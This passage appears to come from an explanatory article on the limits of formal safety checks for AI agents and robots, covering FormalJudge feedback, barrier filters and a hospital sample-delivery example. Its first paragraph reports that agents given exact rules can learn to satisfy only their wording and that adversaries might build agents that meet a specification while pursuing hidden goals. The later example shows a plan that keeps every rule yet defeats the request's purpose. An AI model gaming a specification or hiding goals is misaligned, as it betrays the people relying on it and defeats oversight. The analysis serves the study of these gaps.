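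FormalJudge can also send its findings back to the agent. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% after three rounds of revision. The feedback is useful if the rules are complete, but an agent that receives the exact rules can learn to satisfy only their wording. Zhou and colleagues warn that adversaries might build agents that meet a specification while pursuing hidden goals.

### A plan that keeps every rule

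These guarantees cover only the rules someone wrote down, and most also assume a particular model of the world. In the barrier example, suppose someone leaves a trolley at position 7. The filter still allows the robot to move from 6 to 8, and the robot hits the trolley even though *h* stays at 2 or above. Better sensors could fix this by updating *h* when something blocks the way.

An incomplete set of rules is harder to fix. Suppose a nurse asks a language model to send a blood sample to the laboratory, and the model passes the job to a robot's planner with three rules: stay at least 1 metre from people, never run out of charge, and arrive within two hours. The corridors are crowded, so the planner has the robot wait in an empty side room until visiting time ends, and the sample arrives after an hour and fifty minutes. The sample is useless by then because it had to arrive within an hour.

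None of the methods would have prevented this. The robot never came close enough to anyone for the safe controller to take over, and it always had as much charge as the shield required. A verifier could have proved in advance that the network would never exceed its speed limit. FormalJudge, given the same three rules, would have found that the robot obeyed them all.

The hospital could shorten the deadline to an hour, but under the next plan the robot might leave the sample beside a hot radiator for half that time. Staff can keep adding rules, though each one covers only a failure somebody has thought of. Enforced limits therefore work better for preventing a collision, which a distance sensor can detect, than for ensuring that a delivery is useful. Someone has to compare the plan with the reason for the request to catch the wasted sample before the robot sets off. The language model could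 do this if the nurse had mentioned the one-hour limit, but the check would again depend on the model's judgement.
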